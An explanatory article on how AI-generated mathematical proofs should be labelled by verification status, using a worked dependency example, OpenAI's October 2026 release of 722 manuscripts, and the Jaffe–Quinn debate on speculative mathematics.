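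"Proved" and "verified" are strong words for drafts that only language models have checked. Abdelmoneum and colleagues acknowledge that the verifying agents don't replace expert review, and that a finished project may still contain errors, gaps and results that others had already published. But a person or program that sees only the graph could easily take "proved" in its usual sense. Labels that name the check, such as "proof drafted" and "accepted by a model", would prevent this. Separate labels for refuted claims and claims whose proofs failed would also help, because a claim whose proof failed is still an open conjecture.

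The system records novelty separately. The agent that reviews the literature starts by assuming that the main claim is already known and tries to find the source. It then labels the claim open, partly known, known, or equivalent to something known.

The graph also helps the system choose what to work on. When it searches among several proof strategies, 25% of each strategy's score depends on how many later claims a proof would unblock. Another 40% is a model's estimate of how promising the strategy is, and the rest covers cost, depth and variety. This directs effort to the lemmas that the most other results depend on. If a checker wrongly accepts one of these lemmas, the error also affects the most results, so a pipeline with limited capacity for Lean proofs or expert review should check these lemmas first.

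Abdelmoneum and colleagues have not yet measured how reliable the system's theorems are. They call for experts to assess them.

### A theorem that relies on an unchecked lemma

Suppose a pipeline is trying to prove that n¹¹ − n is a multiple of 33 for every whole number n. Its graph contains five claims, and the second is the false conjecture about odd numbers from the first section.

| Claim, for every whole number n | Relies on | Check | Status at first | Status once claim 2 is refuted |
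|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. n³ − n is a multiple of 3 | nothing | Lean's kernel | Established | Established |
| 2. nᵏ − n is a multiple of k for every odd k above 1 | nothing | A program tested k = 3, 5 and 7 | Conjecture | Refuted |
| 3. n¹¹ − n is a multiple of 11 | claim 2 | Lean's kernel, assuming claim 2 | Established if claim 2 is true | Conjecture |
| 4. n¹¹ − n is a multiple of 3 | claim 1 | Lean's kernel | Established | Established |
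| 5. n¹¹ − n is a multiple of 33 | claims 3 and 4 | Lean's kernel, assuming claim 2 | Established if claim 2 is true | Conjecture |

Claim 3 is claim 2 with k = 11. Claim 4 follows from claim 1, because n³ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 3, and repeatedly replacing n³ with n turns n¹¹ into n. Claim 5 follows from claims 3 and 4, because 3 and 11 have no common factor.

Lean has checked every step of the proof of claim 5, and the proof contains no mistakes. But it shows only that n¹¹ − n is a multiple of 33 *if* claim 2 is true. An announcement that left out this condition would misstate what has been proved, even if it correctly said that Lean had accepted the proof.

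Then the pipeline tests k = 9, which refutes claim 2, and claims 3 and 5 go back to being conjectures. Their Lean proofs still compile, but a proof that starts from a false assumption gives no reason to believe its conclusion. Claims 1 and 4 don't depend on claim 2, so they keep their status.

Claims 3 and 5 have lost their support, but nobody has refuted them, and both are true. If the pipeline changes "odd" to "prime" in claim 2, it gets Fermat's little theorem, which has a proof. Since 11 is prime, claim 3 still follows, and so does claim 5. Deleting everything built on the false lemma would have discarded two true results when the lemma needed only a small repair.

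The record for claim 5 lists only claims 3 and 4, so the pipeline has to go back two steps to discover the problem with claim 2. If the record just said "established", someone would have to remember to change it. It is safer to store each claim's own check and direct dependencies, and to work out its conditions from the graph every time. Lean can do this for code, because its list of the axioms behind a theorem includes any gap or added axiom further back in the proof. Papers written in ordinary language have only citations, which don't distinguish results the proof needs from those the author mentions as background.

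### Ten steps at 95%

Most unproved lemmas are more believable than claim 2. A trained judge may have accepted them, or an expert may have read them quickly and found no errors. Small doubts still add up, as they did for the theorem that relied on twenty earlier results. If a theorem relies on ten such lemmas, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. If Lean checks five of them, only the other five can be wrong, and the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

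The theorem, like claim 5, may be true even if a step in its proof is wrong, so 60% is the chance that the argument holds as written. That figure also assumes that errors in the steps are independent. If one model checked all ten steps and tends to be right or wrong about them together, the chance that all ten are right is higher, possibly as high as 95%. But then a mistake in one step is a reason to recheck the other nine.

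A reader can do this arithmetic only if the steps and their checks are recorded. Otherwise, a final theorem that depends on ten unchecked steps looks the same as one that depends on none.

### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026, mathematicians had to sort proved from unproved claims on a much larger scale. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had not yet released the proofs and was consulting mathematicians about how to release them.

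OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

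Leech, Fraser and Grietzer looked through the release in its first four days for *On mass-produced math* (2026). They report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, an extraordinary number for one model but roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. Readers can calculate that percentage only because OpenAI published the number of attempts.

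Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the manuscripts in OpenAI's repository came with a complete Lean proof. At the time, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and the Xena blog later found about 38 results whose code omits the paper's main theorem. For the manuscripts without a complete Lean proof, OpenAI put a general warning in the repository's introductory file. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the warning that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

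On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. This is a real case of the five-claim example. The manuscripts no longer support the withdrawn results, though the results may still be true. OpenAI handled the update well. It traced the two dependent papers within a day and recorded the withdrawals in a public history file.

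By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. With the withdrawals, that makes 17 proofs, a small share of the 722 manuscripts. This total includes only proofs whose errors people or models had found within four days, so the true share is probably higher.

### What readers could tell about each result

Readers could learn much more about some results than about others. One 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Somebody outside OpenAI has rerun the Lean version of the proof. The formal statement takes up nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can compare it with the announced theorem in minutes. A claim record for this result would be easy to fill in,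 with the status "established by Lean's kernel".

Another manuscript sets out to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation such as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Even if a referee had read the whole proof and found no mistake, the theorem would still have depended on those two results being correct. A list of solved problems would leave out this condition, which readers could find in the manuscript.

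In the *OpenAI Math Collection*, outsiders tried to make the statuses easier to see. They indexed 188 of the papers, sorted them into 103 families and put a badge on each family that has a Lean proof. The badges help, but a family can contain several papers, so a badge doesn't show which of them Lean has checked.

A week before the release, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) set out what companies should publish with such results. The table compares some of its recommendations with what OpenAI did.

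| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| A repository that no AI company controls, with a record of changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with a record of changes |
| A Lean proof where possible, and otherwise a clear statement of how much is formalized | Complete Lean proofs for 42%, and a general warning about the others |
| The prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Both, for ten results |
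| The time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| How many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | The total number attempted, about 4,000 |

OpenAI says it drew on these recommendations, is looking into repositories hosted by the mathematical community, and will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. The biggest shortcoming was the general warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," which applies equally to a manuscript that several specialists have read and one that nobody has read. To decide how far to trust a manuscript, a reader needs to know whether specialists have read it.

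AGMAI gives an example of a more precise label for a paper, "formalized modulo standard results that are accepted by the community". This label separates what Lean has checked from the standard results that the proof still assumes.

### An older argument about labels

Mathematicians argued about labelling unproved work long before language models could write proofs. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn started the best-known debate in 1993 with their article *Theoretical Mathematics*. At the time, ideas from physics were leading to striking mathematical claims, often without complete proofs. Jaffe and Quinn didn't want to stop this work. They compared it to theoretical physics, where theorists make predictions and experimenters test them, and suggested that rigorous proof plays the role of experiment in mathematics.

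They wanted authors to label speculative work clearly, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof" when they lacked a full proof. They also wanted whoever later supplied the proof to get a large share of the credit. Otherwise, they feared, a famous mathematician could announce a result and take all the credit, leaving others unsure what to rely on and with little reason to finish the proof. One of their examples was William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a large class of three-dimensional spaces, because Thurston had never published a complete proof.

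Thurston replied in 1994 with *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, arguing that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding and that theorems are only one part of this. Thurston had earlier proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so rapidly that other people were driven out of the subject. With geometrization, Thurston therefore put more effort into teaching the ideas and the background needed to understand them, and many others went on to prove their own results. Michael Atiyah also replied, agreeing with much of the detail in Jaffe and Quinn's article but disliking its authoritarian tone. Atiyah pointed out that new ideas are often uncertain while people are still developing them. Witten, now a member of AGMAI, also replied.

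Thurston had a good answer to the complaint about credit, since someone who teaches a community how to think about a problem has contributed at least as much as someone who writes out the last details. His answer is weaker as an objection to labeling proofs as incomplete, because people can still learn the ideas in a proof they know is incomplete.

The case for labels is stronger with AI. A speculative paper in 1993 often looked speculative, and its author could answer questions about it. The manuscripts in OpenAI's release are written as finished proofs, and AGMAI notes that AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can't understand or verify. Readers therefore can't rely on a paper's style or a conversation with its author to reveal a weak step.

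Jaffe and Quinn's worry about unfinished work also applies, because a mathematician who spends a year checking and repairing an unverified manuscript may get little credit if everyone already treats it as a solution. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sums up a meeting of 32 mathematicians two weeks after the release. It recommends that universities give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics and give less weight to being first, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It also recommends that authors take responsibility for their claims even when Lean or an AI system has checked them.

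### Release early, or check first?

If a company already has the proofs, there is a strong case for releasing them quickly. After OpenAI's announcement in September, a doctoral student working on a famous problem could not know whether the model had already solved it. Such students could lose a large part of their thesis work if release is delayed by a few months. Publication also lets many specialists check results at once, each in their own area. AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible, and that they state the formalization status where waiting for a Lean proof would take too long. It says a clear plurality supported these recommendations.

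The objection is that companies save money and time by leaving the checking to others. At three hours each, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting failed attempts. At the pace of First Proof's referees, experts would need more than 1,100 *days* to read the 722 manuscripts. They would probably take longer, since many of the manuscripts may be as hard to read as the zeta paper. Mathematicians also can't easily ignore the release, since any manuscript might correctly solve the problem they are working on.

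AGMAI accepts both arguments. It wants early release, but also wants companies to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, rewrite the proofs in a readable style and pay for much of the work of understanding them. Independent nonprofit institutions would decide how to spend the money, so that the companies don't direct the research. AGMAI also criticizes companies for using mathematical results as marketing, and would prefer them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs about major AI results, but it defends continuing to test its internal models as a way to develop better tools for scientists.

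Lean proofs settle part of the dispute, because a reader who trusts the kernel only has to check the statement and its definitions. Manuscripts without Lean proofs cause the most difficulty. A company that can produce a proof in three hours usually has the resources to label it with the unproved results it depends on and the people or models that have checked it. Releasing the proof early with these labels seems better than a long delay or a general warning.

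Labels that mark claims as proved or unproved have to stay up to date after other people start using the results. Four other manuscripts in OpenAI's release cite the zeta result, and Leech and colleagues link to follow-up work on it outside the release. OpenAI can trace an error through its own repository, as it did with the sign error, but it has no list of the outside papers and pipelines that have copied a lemma. Anyone who copies a lemma therefore needs to record which version they used and check whether it has since changed. A pipeline could run this check before each round and return any claim that relied on a withdrawn manuscript to its list of conjectures.
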